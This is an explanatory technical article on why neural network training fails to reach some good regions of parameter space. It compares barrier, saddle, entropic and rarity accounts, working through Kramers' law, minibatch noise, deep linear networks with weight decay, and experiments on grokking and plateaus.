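# Activation barriers and hard-to-find regions of parameter space in neural network training

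## Loss landscapes, basins and what training can reach

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training searches for parameter settings with which the network does its task well, usually by making many small corrections, each meant to lower the network's error a little. The search sometimes misses a good setting that is known to exist, or reaches one only after a long stretch with no apparent improvement.

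One explanation for why training fails to reach some good regions of parameter space borrows the idea of an activation barrier from chemistry. Hydrogen and oxygen can share a container for years without forming water because their molecules would first have to pass through a state of higher energy. The activation barrier is the difference in energy between that state and the starting one. On this account, a network in training can stay at parameters that work moderately well because every path to better ones first passes through worse ones. Other researchers doubt that such barriers matter in large networks, or attribute the difficulty to slow descent, random noise, or the small size of the region being sought.

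### Loss, descent and noise

The loss L(θ) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on its training data. For a classifier, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. An untrained network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes therefore has a loss of log 10, about 2.3. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each parameter setting θ is L(θ), over a space with one dimension for each parameter.

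Gradient descent moves through the landscape by computing the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and stepping the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The step size η is the learning rate. With small enough steps, the loss only falls, and descent reaches some low-loss set. A basin consists of all the starting points from which descent reaches the same low-loss set.

In practice, training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the full gradient at each step from a minibatch of B randomly chosen examples. The estimate has a random error with variance proportional to 1/B. Each step multiplies this error by the learning rate η, so it adds noise with variance proportional to η²/B. Covering a given amount of descent takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the variance of the accumulated noise is proportional to η/B. Physicists treat this ratio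 as an effective temperature. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) also arrives at this ratio, finding that the continuous-time description of SGD is correct only if η/B stays fixed while η and B both shrink.

The analogy with temperature has limits, which affect any formula borrowed from physics. A physical system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). For SGD, the training loss takes the place of E only if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions, a result of Chaudhari and Soatto that *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites. Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. The formula also describes a system that has reached equilibrium, whereas a network in training is still changing. It is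 therefore safe to use "hotter" and "colder" to mean more and less noise, but a waiting time calculated from the temperature is a hypothesis that needs checking.

Gradient descent stalls where the gradient vanishes, and the curvature determines what kind of point it has reached. If the loss curves upward in every direction, the point is a local minimum. If the loss curves downward in at least one direction, the point is a saddle, which gradient descent can take a long time to leave because the slope nearby can be very small. In a flat region, the curvature is close to zero in many directions. A metastable state is a local minimum that is not the best one and that training leaves only if noise carries it over a barrier.

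These cases can produce similar loss curves. A plateau is any long stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes, and *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) pointed out that a level loss curve is consistent with parameters stuck in a flat region, oscillating around a minimum, or moving around a large obstacle. Telling these apart requires looking at the curvature. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) measured it in a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that had to pick one of 20 candidate answers using a short selector code. The network soon learned which 20 candidates were possible, but then made no use of the selector for thousands of steps. During that plateau the largest curvature was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005, so the network was at a saddle, and the downward curvature leading out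 of it was some 500 times weaker than the curvature in the steepest direction.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

A network can represent a solution if some setting of its parameters implements it, but training may not find that setting. The clearest demonstrations of this hold the architecture fixed and vary the training.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. Trained on problems and answers alone, it got fewer than 1% right. The same architecture reached 100% when the training text at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then removed a few at a time until only the problem and the answer remained. Both networks ended up with the same task and the same input, so the space that ordinary training searched did contain parameters that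 multiply correctly. A twelve-layer network did no better under ordinary training. Bai and colleagues describe the failed network as stuck in a local optimum. Their evidence is that the loss on the middle digits of the answer stays flat although those digits still produce gradients, but this would look much the same at a saddle.

The training data can also affect which solution a network learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected, for every graph whose diameter is at most 3^L. A simple rule of thumb, based on how many links each point has, also gives the right answer on typical random graphs but fails on some others. Which of the two methods a transformer learns depends on the graphs in its training set.

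Papailiopoulos's public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers gives a rough measure of the gap. In the spring of 2026, the smallest entry with parameters set by hand had 10 parameters, while the smallest trained entry had 62. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, reduced the trained figure to 57 and called the excess over hand-built models the "discoverability gap". This is weaker evidence than the multiplication result, because the hand-built and trained entries use different architectures and so have different landscapes. But Zarechnev also found that training on more sums with long chains of carries raised the success rate from about one random start in ten to three out of three, in models of nearly identical size.

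Two such networks differ in their circuits, the parts of a trained network that carry out identifiable computations. In the successful multiplier, attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in the first layer multiply pairs of digits and store the products, and heads in the second layer fetch the products needed for each digit of the answer. The failed network has no such circuit. Even a network that scores well may not have the right circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, stresses that two models can give identical outputs by radically different computations.

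### Two definitions of a loss barrier

Suppose that two training runs end at parameter settings A and B. The easiest way to look for a barrier between them is to walk in a straight line from one to the other and record the loss. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the standard definition:

straight-line barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)A + λB), minus ½[L(A) + L(B)]

The barrier between A and B is the highest loss on the straight line between them minus the mean loss of the two ends. The peak usually lies near the midpoint. This definition assumes that A and B have about the same loss. If A is much worse than B, a line that runs downhill all the way from A to B still has a positive barrier, because its highest point is A, whose loss is above the mean. For a network that has to leave A, the relevant height is the rise in loss above L(A).

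Nothing obliges training to walk in a straight line, however. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, took over from chemistry the minimum energy path, the path from A to B whose highest loss is as low as possible. With the same baseline as before, it yields the second definition:

best-path barrier = min over all paths from A to B of the highest loss on the path, minus ½[L(A) + L(B)]

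The straight line between two solutions can have a high loss barrier even when a curved path between them has none. Suppose a network with two weights computes w₁w₂x and the target is x, so that the loss at x = 1 is (1 − w₁w₂)². Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a perfect solution, including A = (10, 0.1) and B = (0.1, 10). Their midpoint is (5.05, 5.05), where the product is about 25.5 and the loss is about 600. But the loss stays at zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which connects A to B by lowering one weight as the other rises. The straight line cuts across the inside of this curve's bend, where the product is too large. Moving A and B further apart along the curve can make the straight-line barrier arbitrarily large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) makes this point with a near-identical example.

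The same toy network also has a real barrier. The point C = (−10, −0.1) is another perfect solution, but at least one weight must pass through zero on any path from A to C. The product is then zero and the loss is 1, so every path has a barrier of at least 1. The path with the lowest barrier goes through the origin, which is a saddle.

In larger networks, the loss can also be high along the straight line between two trained networks because their neurons are in different orders. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but moves it to a distant point in parameter space. Halfway between two independently trained networks, each neuron is therefore a blend of two unrelated ones. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's removes most of the barrier if the networks are very wide. In the narrower networks that Kiss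 and colleagues tried, a large barrier remained after reordering.

The best-path barrier matters for whether training is trapped, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network with a million parameters. Draxler and colleagues approximated it by placing a chain of intermediate networks between A and B, then adjusting each network's parameters to reduce its loss while moving only at right angles to the chain. They added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was still high. For a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the training loss averaged 0.016 at the ends and 0.032 at the highest point of the paths they found, compared with 2.3 for the untrained network. On a harder set with a hundred classes, the loss was 0.35 at the ends and 0.54 at the highest point.

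Any path found between two networks gives only an upper bound on the loss barrier between them. Finding a low-loss path proves that no high barrier separates them, but a search may fail to find such a path even when one exists. Researchers call the existence of a low-loss path between two trained networks mode connectivity. It holds between networks that have both trained successfully, so it does not by itself show that there is an easy path from a poor solution to a good one.

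### Metal grains and shallow circuits

An exchange on the AI Alignment Forum sets out the disagreement over that last question. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposed that gradient descent is biased towards general circuits over shallow ones. A shallow circuit might memorise the answer to one training example, and only that example reinforces it. A general circuit helps with many examples, so each of them reinforces it, and in time it displaces the shallow ones. Pope offered this as an explanation of grokking, in which a network generalises abruptly, long after it has fitted its training data.

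A commenter objected that the shallow circuit must be removed first, and that removing it lowers accuracy because it contributes to correct answers. The commenter compared this with a block of metal made of many small crystal grains. A single large crystal would have lower energy, but the grains of many metals do not merge even over geological time. Each atom needs extra energy to leave its grain, and the speed of grain growth falls exponentially with the height of this activation barrier.

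The defender of the downhill route replied that a network with many parameters is unlikely to have many places where the slope is zero in every direction. Almost always, some direction will weaken the shallow circuit and strengthen the general one while barely increasing the loss. The commenter objected that training has made the parameters depend on one another, so they don't each offer an independent chance of escape. The commenter gave the example of a memory chip with millions of connections, where changing any single connection makes the chip worse, but adding a whole row of cells and removing a column might make it better. The commenter also didn't see how small steps could turn one design of multiplier circuit into a quite different one without passing through a circuit that multiplies badly. The defender accepted that local minima are possible but expected them to be rare in large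 networks, and outlined how a network could hold two algorithms at once and gradually shift from one to the other.

Both sides were arguing from plausibility. Neither had measured the best-path barrier between a network's shallow solution and its general one, which would decide the matter. The case for a way down is strong if the curvature in each direction is independent and equally likely to be upward or downward. With n parameters, the chance that all n curve upward is then 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible for any network of practical size. But as the commenter rightly argued, the points that training reaches are not random. The memory chip is also a poor guide because a connection on a chip is either there or not, while training can change a weight by a thousandth.

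### Four views, and what noise should do

The exchange includes two of the four current views. They predict different effects from increasing the noise, so varying the noise is the most useful way to investigate the dispute experimentally.

The barrier view is that training sits in a metastable state and must climb over a rise in the loss to leave it. More noise should then sharply reduce the escape time, much as heat speeds up a chemical reaction under Arrhenius's law.

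On one view, a descending path nearly always exists, but saddles and shallow slopes make training slow to follow it. Noise may help by moving the parameters off a saddle, but the time training takes should depend on noise much less strongly than it would if there were a barrier to climb.

According to the volume view, low-loss paths exist, but noise keeps training off them because the low-loss region narrows along the way and random fluctuations push the parameters back towards wider parts of it. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, call such a narrowing an entropic barrier. The push is proportional to the temperature and vanishes without noise, so more noise should make training take longer to get across such a barrier.

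On the rarity view, the good region is so small, or so surrounded by bad settings, that training has no slope to follow towards it. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) reports a similar pattern along computed paths from local minima to the best one, where the loss stayed flat and slightly bumpy until it dropped suddenly near the end. More noise would widen the search without giving it a direction, and too much would push training out of a small region as soon as it got there.

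It is hard to change the noise in training without changing anything else. A higher learning rate adds noise but also lengthens every step, which by itself speeds up a slow descent. A smaller minibatch adds noise without changing the step size, but the network sees less data per step, so the length of a plateau can change a lot when measured in steps and only a little when measured in examples. Sahasrabudhe varied both on the selector task and measured the plateau by the amount of data processed. The plateau lasted longer with more noise. Noise should shorten the time spent in a local minimum, so this result is evidence against a barrier there. The view that training is slowly descending from a saddle is right about the saddle, but it doesn't explain why noise would prolong the plateau.

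## The view that training must climb over barriers

Physics has a formula for how long noise takes to carry a system over a barrier, so the barrier view predicts how long a plateau should last and how its length should depend on the learning rate. Arrhenius proposed how the time depends on temperature in 1889, for chemical reactions, and Hendrik Kramers derived the rest of the formula in 1940.

### Kramers' law

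*Energy Landscapes and Rare Events* (E, Ren and Vanden-Eijnden) starts with a landscape that has a single parameter x and height V(x) = ¼(1 − x²)². It has minima at −1 and 1, with a hill of height ¼ between them. A particle that starts at −1 and only moves downhill never leaves. With noise, it jitters around −1 for a long time and then suddenly crosses the hill.

While the particle is in the left-hand well, noise keeps pushing it up the sides and the slope keeps returning it. At temperature T, the equilibrium formula exp(−E/T) then puts the particle near the hilltop for a fraction of the time proportional to exp(−ΔV/T), where ΔV is the height of the hill above the minimum. Multiplying this fraction by the speed at which the particle drifts off the hilltop gives the rate of escape, and the average wait is the inverse of the rate:

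escape time ≈ 2π/√(ab) · exp(ΔV/T)

Here a is the curvature at the bottom of the well and b is the downward curvature at the hilltop. In the example, a = 2, b = 1 and T = 0.03, so the average wait is about 18,000 units of time, while the particle settles into the well in about half a unit. Halving the temperature would make the wait about 4,000 times longer.

To apply this to SGD, suppose that the gradient noise has variance σ² in every direction. The temperature is then ησ²/2, and σ² is proportional to 1/B. Taking logarithms gives

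ln(escape time) = constant + 2ΔL/(ησ²)

so a plot of ln(escape time) against B/η should be a straight line whose slope gives the barrier. Researchers call this Arrhenius scaling. There is one small correction. Kramers' formula gives the wait as a time, and each training step covers an amount η of it, so the number of steps has an extra factor of 1/η.

The formula is exact only when the temperature is far below the barrier, although the simulations in *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) still follow it approximately at a temperature of about a fifth of the barrier. Where the formula is exact, a network that has waited a thousand epochs (passes through the training data) is no closer to escaping than one that has just arrived. The spread of escape times across repeated runs should therefore be about as large as their average,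 which would not happen in a slow descent from a fixed starting point.

### From one parameter to millions

The exponential part of the one-parameter result still holds when there are many minima, as in a real network, and SGD moves in finite steps. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*. The expected number of steps to reach the best minimum grows as exp(E/η), where η is the step size and E depends on the landscape and the noise. Their upper and lower bounds agree.

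The climb that determines E may be off the direct route. Azizian and colleagues ran SGD on a landscape with two parameters and three minima, starting in the middle one. Some runs fell into the wrong neighbour, which was deeper than the starting point, and the time they took to climb back out accounted for most of the average time. With 500 runs at each learning rate, the logarithm of the number of steps was close to a straight line in 1/η (R² = 0.99), and a line with the predicted slope fitted nearly as well. This is the best case for the barrier view. If the landscape has deep traps and noise acts everywhere, long waits are unavoidable and get exponentially longer as the learning rate falls. But the proof requires noise in every direction at every point.

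The shape of the well matters as well as the height of the barrier. With many parameters, the factor in front of the exponential depends on the curvature in every direction: a wide well and a narrow pass both make the wait longer. If some directions are exactly flat, as they usually are in neural networks, the classical factor is infinite. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, worked out what replaces it. They start from the volume of the region in the well where the loss is below some small value ε. If that volume shrinks as ε^λ, the wait is proportional to

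T^(λ − d/2) · exp(ΔL/T)

where d is the number of parameters. (In some wells there is also a logarithmic factor.) An ordinary bowl has λ = d/2, and the power of T disappears. Each flat direction lowers λ by a half, so ten of them add a factor of T⁻⁵, or 10¹⁵ at a temperature of 0.001. Two traps with equally high barriers can therefore hold a network for very different times. Wang and Zhu assume that the saddle has no flat directions of its own, however. In a real network it would probably have many, and these would offset part of the effect.

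### Minibatch noise is not heat

Kramers' law assumes that noise is equally strong at every point and in every direction, and that it consists of many small kicks. Wang and Zhu point out that their formula does not cover SGD, whose noise depends on the network's current parameters. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) summarises several ways in which researchers have found that SGD noise differs from these assumptions. The noise tends to be strongest in the directions of highest curvature, which helps a network leave narrow minima. It may also include rare, very large kicks, in which case a single one can carry the network over a barrier that small kicks would take very long to cross.

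The noise gets weaker as the network improves, and this departure changes the formula more than any other. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) derived this weakening for the mean-square loss in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*. The gradient on one example is the network's error on that example multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. When the errors are small, the gradients are small too, so the average gradient varies less from one minibatch to the next. The variance of the noise is roughly proportional to the loss. At the same η and B, a network therefore has a lower effective temperature in a low-loss minimum than in a high-loss one.

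Mori and colleagues show that this is equivalent to ordinary noise on a landscape whose height is ln L instead of L. The escape time then depends on the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum:

escape time ∝ [L(saddle)/L(minimum)]^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

Here h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route and n is the number of directions with appreciable curvature. If B/(ηh) is 100 and we ignore the smaller terms, a climb from a loss of 1.00 to 1.01 lengthens the wait by a factor of only 2.7. A climb from 0.01 to 0.02 is just as high but lengthens the wait by a factor of about 10³⁰. At a loss of exactly zero there is no minibatch noise, so the network never leaves the minimum.

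This result has the learning rate in the exponent, so *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) is wrong to describe it as a power-law dependence on the learning rate. For a given pair of losses, ln(escape time) is still linear in B/η. An Arrhenius plot therefore cannot distinguish Kramers' formula from Mori's, and reading a barrier height off the slope assumes that the noise is uniform.

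Mori and colleagues measured the noise in two image classifiers and found it roughly proportional to the loss late in training. They also tested the escape formula on a network with ten hidden units that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. After training it to a loss of about 0.035, they changed the learning rate and timed how long the loss took to rise past various thresholds. The times followed the predicted power law with n set to 9, close to their estimate of 10 from the curvature. This supports their account of the noise, but it is weaker evidence about barriers because the experiment timed how long the loss took to reach a given value and did not establish that there was a saddle there.

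In some places minibatch noise vanishes whatever the loss. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, then for most common activation functions every example gives those weights a gradient of zero, so no minibatch can revive the neuron. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, call such a region an invariant set and show that noise can pull a network towards it. Near the set, the noise is proportional to the distance from it. A weight that random minibatches multiply by 1.5 or by 0.5, equally often, stays the same on average, but one step of each kind leaves it at three quarters of its size, so in a typical run it shrinks towards zero. In one dimension the pull exceeds the push whenever

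L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at the set and D″(0), which is proportional to η/B, measures how quickly the noise grows with distance. With enough noise, the condition holds even where the loss curves downward. More noise then holds the network in place more firmly, the opposite of what heat does to a chemical reaction.

### A network with an exactly known barrier

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinear step in between. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss landscape has saddles and, under some conditions, traps. The task splits into independent features, or modes, each with a target strength. Take a single mode of strength 0.8 and a network of three layers with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The product s = w₁w₂w₃ is the strength that the network has learned. An L2 penalty adds a charge for large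 weights, here with strength β = 0.2:

loss = ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 0.8)² + ½β(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

For a given product s, the penalty is lowest when all three weights equal the cube root of s. Substituting this gives the lowest loss at which the network can have strength s:

F(s) = ½(s − 0.8)² + 0.3·s^(2/3)

This function has a local minimum at s = 0, where the network has learned nothing and F = 0.320. The best solution is near s = 0.56, where F ≈ 0.233. Between them is a hilltop near s = 0.017, where F ≈ 0.326. Every path from zero to the best solution must pass through s = 0.017, and no weights with that product have a lower loss. The best-path barrier is therefore exactly the height of the hill, 0.0064, whereas a search for paths gives only an upper bound.

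The hill exists because the feature reduces the error only when all three layers carry it. Raising each weight from zero to a small value w adds 0.3w² to the penalty but reduces the error term by only about 0.8w³, so the loss keeps rising until w is about 0.26. With two layers, the error reduction is also proportional to w², so it either exceeds the penalty from the start or never does, and there is no hill. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) showed more generally, in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, that weight decay, another name for this penalty, can create bad minima at zero in networks with more than one hidden layer.

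If the noise were thermal, a barrier of 0.0064 would multiply the wait by about 600 at a temperature of 0.001. Halving the temperature to 0.0005 would multiply the wait by about 600 again.

If the penalty changes during training, the trap can make a network's state depend on its history. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derived the critical penalties for networks of any depth. For three layers and a strength of 0.8, a network that has learned the feature keeps it as the penalty rises, until the learned solution stops being a minimum at β = 0.351. If the penalty then falls below 0.351 again, a network without noise never relearns the feature, because s = 0 remains a local minimum at every positive penalty. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis, and it also occurs when a magnet stays magnetised after the external field is removed.

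There is also a second threshold, at β = 0.295. Below it, the learned solution has the lower total loss. Between 0.295 and 0.351, the learned solution still exists, but the total loss is lower at zero. Solving for the minima and the hilltop at three penalties gives:

| Penalty β | Loss at s = 0 | Barrier to leaving s = 0 | Loss of the learned solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.320 | 0.00000001 | 0.003 |
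| 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.0064 | 0.233 |
| 0.32 | 0.320 | 0.028 | 0.340 |

For small penalties the barrier is about β³/(2 × 0.8²), so a tenfold cut in the penalty lowers it a thousandfold.

### Trapping networks on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks*, put networks into such a trap and measured how long they took to escape. Their three-layer linear network had 170 parameters and two features to learn, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. Using 50 random seeds, they first trained it with a penalty of 0.361, just high enough to wipe out the weaker feature, then lowered the penalty to 0.32 and waited for the feature to return. The trapped networks took about 5,500 epochs to learn both features, while networks that started from random weights at a penalty of 0.32 took about 10.

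Ersoy and Wiesner then repeated the escape at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005. The logarithm of the average escape time was nearly linear in 1/temperature, with R² = 0.991. This is the most direct evidence that escape times in a network can follow Kramers' law. If escape time had instead followed a power law, inversely proportional to the learning rate, the same fit would have had an R² of about 0.91, but five points are too few to rule out other curves.

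Ersoy and Wiesner's figure for the height of the barrier does not follow from their own equations. They calculate that the lowest path out of the trap rises by only 0.003, while the slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, give or take 0.05. They attribute this fiftyfold gap to the many directions in a space of 170 dimensions. However, two of their equations differ by a factor that depends on depth. Ladewig and colleagues use the correct factor, and their formula predicts that the two features are lost at penalties of 0.351 and 0.411, close to the 0.36 and 0.42 found in the experiments. With that factor, the top of the barrier at β = 0.32 is near s = 0.09, not at the 0.41 that the paper gives, and the barrier is 0.028, which reduces the gap to about fivefold.

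The extra directions cannot explain a fivefold gap either. In Kramers' formula, their curvature enters through the factor in front of the exponential. That factor does not depend on the temperature, so it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Ersoy and Wiesner also describe the pass as wider than the well, which should shorten the wait. Some of the gap may arise because their fit leaves out the extra 1/η in the number of steps, which steepens the line when the learning rate varies. Some may also come from the temperature scale, which they estimated from the gradient noise summed over all directions. Any error in that estimate carries over directly into the fitted barrier.

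The penalty of 0.32, which lies between the two thresholds, has a further problem. The escaped network makes smaller errors than the trapped one, but its total loss, which training minimises, is higher (0.340 against 0.320 for the weaker feature). The barrier to going back is only about 0.009, less than a third of the barrier to getting out. Under thermal noise, a network should therefore fall back into the trap much faster than it escaped.

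Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, raise a more basic doubt about whether minibatch noise can produce this escape at all. For the same kind of network, trained to fill in missing entries of a matrix, they proved that with small enough penalties and learning rates, SGD can jump from a solution with more features to one with fewer, but has no chance of jumping back. When the weights that carry a feature are very small, the gradient that would strengthen them is even smaller, because it contains the product of the other layers' weights. The penalty shrinks these weights at a steady rate, and no choice of minibatch can reverse that.

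Wang and Jacot also observed the downward jumps. In a problem with a 2 × 2 matrix and one missing entry, a three-layer network dropped its surplus feature after about 2,000 steps and then filled in the entry correctly. On a harder version, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did. They conclude that treating SGD as gradient descent plus thermal noise is misleading, since thermal noise would allow jumps in both directions.

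Ersoy and Wiesner report the kind of jump that Wang and Jacot rule out. Their penalty of 0.32 is not small, but that does not remove the conflict, because a larger penalty shrinks unused weights faster. At the learning rate of 0.08 that Ersoy and Wiesner used to compare trapped and random starts, the penalty shrinks an unused weight by about 2.6% at every step. With eight steps per epoch, only a billionth of the weight is left after a hundred epochs. It is hard to see how minibatch noise could rebuild a feature from such small weights thousands of epochs later. Adding noise of constant strength directly to the weights would test Kramers' law more cleanly, because that noise does not fade as the weights shrink.

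### From the trap to ordinary training

Even if noise did carry those networks over a barrier, they were behind it only because Ersoy and Wiesner had put them there. At β = 0.32, the top of the barrier is where each layer has a strength of about 0.45. The experiment's random starting weights give each layer a typical strength of around 1, so an ordinary run usually starts past the barrier, which is consistent with it learning both features in 10 epochs. A network could still get stuck behind the barrier by accident, for example if it starts with very small weights or trains for a while with too high a penalty.

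The penalty must also be large for the barrier to matter. Ersoy and Wiesner produced a grokking-like curve with a penalty of 0.0025 by starting a network in the trap and training it on only 25 examples. If the weaker feature has its full strength of 0.8 in those examples, the barrier is about 10⁻⁸. A barrier that low would hardly delay a network under thermal noise, so the long wait in that run probably has another cause. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, one of several rival accounts of grokking, likens the delay to the slow settling of a glass that cooled too fast.

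Ersoy and Wiesner expect the same mechanism in nonlinear networks, because those networks also lose features abruptly as the penalty rises. These abrupt losses are evidence of competing minima, but they don't show that a network in ordinary training starts in the worse minimum or that noise helps it escape. Sahasrabudhe's results on the selector task are evidence against this mechanism in one small transformer.

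*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) applies the idea to language models, giving the rate of a rare transition as exp(−ΔS/ε), where ΔS measures the difficulty of the easiest escape path and ε is the strength of the noise. It argues for an exponential wait partly from parity problems, in which the answer depends on a particular set of k inputs and no smaller set gives any information about it. The number of steps SGD needs to solve these problems grows exponentially with k. But SGD needs those steps to find the right inputs among many, and it would need just as many on a flat loss landscape, where there is no barrier to climb.

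The trap in the linear network depends entirely on the penalty. Ladewig and colleagues show that when the penalty goes to zero, the local minima with missing features turn into saddles. In the three-layer example, when the weights are near zero, the loss then falls in proportion to their cube. The slope is so slight at first that a network with small weights can stay on a plateau for a long time, but it doesn't have to cross a barrier to leave.

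## The view that there is nearly always a way down

This view holds that when a large network appears to be stuck in training, the loss nearly always still falls in some direction, even if only slightly, as it does in the linear network without its weight penalty.

### Why local minima should be rare

The simplest argument for this view is that if the curvature at a critical point is equally likely to be positive or negative in each of n directions, independently of the others, the point has only a 2⁻ⁿ probability of being a local minimum.

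*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) gives a more careful version of this argument, based on physicists' results on random landscapes. At a point of zero gradient, the n curvatures follow a semicircular distribution centred at a value that depends on the loss. Where the loss is high, the centre is near zero and about half of the directions curve downward. At lower losses, the semicircle shifts towards positive curvature. When it has shifted by half its radius, about a fifth of the directions still curve downward. The whole semicircle lies above zero only when the loss is close to the lowest in the landscape. Local minima with high loss therefore become exponentially rare as n grows, and nearly all local minima are almost as good as the best one.

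The commenter in the Alignment Forum exchange objected that training makes the parameters depend on one another, but dependence can also make minima rarer. The curvatures in a random landscape depend on one another, and their values tend to be more spread out than independent values would be, which makes it less likely that all of them are positive. For a random symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, the chance that both curvatures are positive is about 15%, compared with 25% if they were independent.

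The objection is a strong one when something raises all the curvatures together, as a weight penalty does. When every weight in Ersoy and Wiesner's linear network is zero, the penalty alone determines the curvature, which is the same positive number in all 170 directions. If each direction were independently as likely to curve down as up, all 170 would curve up at only about one point in 10⁵¹.

Dauphin and colleagues tested the random-landscape prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, using shrunken images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They located points of zero gradient with Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. As predicted, points with a higher loss had a larger share of downward directions. However, the distribution of curvatures was not a semicircle, and a large number of curvatures were close to zero. Descent along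 a nearly flat direction is very slow, so counting downward directions exaggerates how easy it is to leave a saddle.

The test also sampled different points from those where training spends its time. Gradient descent quickly leaves a saddle with many steep ways down, so it spends longer at saddles with only a few shallow ones. Sahasrabudhe's transformer was at a saddle of this kind during its plateau.

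Even if real loss landscapes resembled random ones, the theory would rule out only local minima with a high training loss. A network that has memorised its training examples can have as low a training loss as one that has learned the rule behind them, and the theory allows any number of local minima with a loss that low.

Some proofs for very wide networks do not rely on randomness. The set of all parameter settings with a loss of at most c may split into disconnected pieces, and *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (2018) calls a piece a spurious valley if it contains no global minimum. If a landscape has no spurious valleys, every starting point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) proves that such paths can get arbitrarily close to the lowest loss in networks with piecewise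 linear activation functions and a hidden layer that has more neurons than there are training examples. If the first hidden layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are examples, all the global minima also lie in a single connected valley.

These conditions are demanding. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one layer would need more than 50,000 neurons. A weight penalty also breaks the result, because it can create a bad minimum at zero that remains in wider networks. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a landscape without spurious valleys can still have flat-bottomed local minima, where the path runs level before it descends, leaving gradient descent no slope to follow.

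### How long it takes to leave a saddle

Let x be a network's displacement from a saddle along a direction with curvature −κ. Near the saddle, the loss is

L ≈ L(saddle) − ½κx²

The slope in this direction is −κx, so gradient descent increases x at the rate κx. The displacement therefore grows exponentially, as x₀·exp(κt) from a starting value x₀, and reaches x₁ after

escape time = ln(x₁/x₀)/κ

With κ = 0.01, a displacement of 0.0001 takes ln(10,000)/0.01 ≈ 921 units of time to grow to 1, or about 9,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The loss hardly changes for most of this time. After 4,600 steps, x is still only 0.01 and the loss has fallen by less than a millionth.

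The starting displacement matters little, because the formula contains only its logarithm. Halving it adds about 690 steps. If the displacement comes from noise, its typical size is proportional to the square root of the temperature, so cutting the temperature a hundredfold makes it ten times smaller and adds about 2,300 steps. Under Kramers' law, however, the same cut from a temperature of 0.03 would multiply the average wait in the one-parameter well with a barrier of ¼ by about 10³⁵⁸.

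Relative to their average, escape times should also vary less across repeated runs than they do for escape over a barrier, where the spread is about as large as the average. In this example, if the starting displacement is drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution around zero in each run, the spread is about 1,100 steps, little more than a tenth of the average.

The escape time is inversely proportional to the curvature, so the curvature matters far more than the starting point. With κ = 0.0001, the same escape takes about 920,000 steps, so a saddle can delay training as long as a barrier would. A network exactly on the saddle never leaves by descent alone. This happens if two neurons have identical weights, because they receive identical gradients from every example and even minibatch noise cannot separate them.

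Dauphin and colleagues proposed an optimiser that divides the gradient in each direction by the absolute value of the curvature there. Ordinary Newton's method divides by the curvature itself, so in directions of negative curvature its steps have the wrong sign and lead back to the saddle. With the absolute value, x grows at the same rate whatever κ is, and takes about 9 units of time instead of 921 to grow from 0.0001 to 1. This suggests a way to test whether a plateau is caused by a saddle or a local minimum, because the method should shorten the time spent near a saddle but cannot take a network out of a local minimum.

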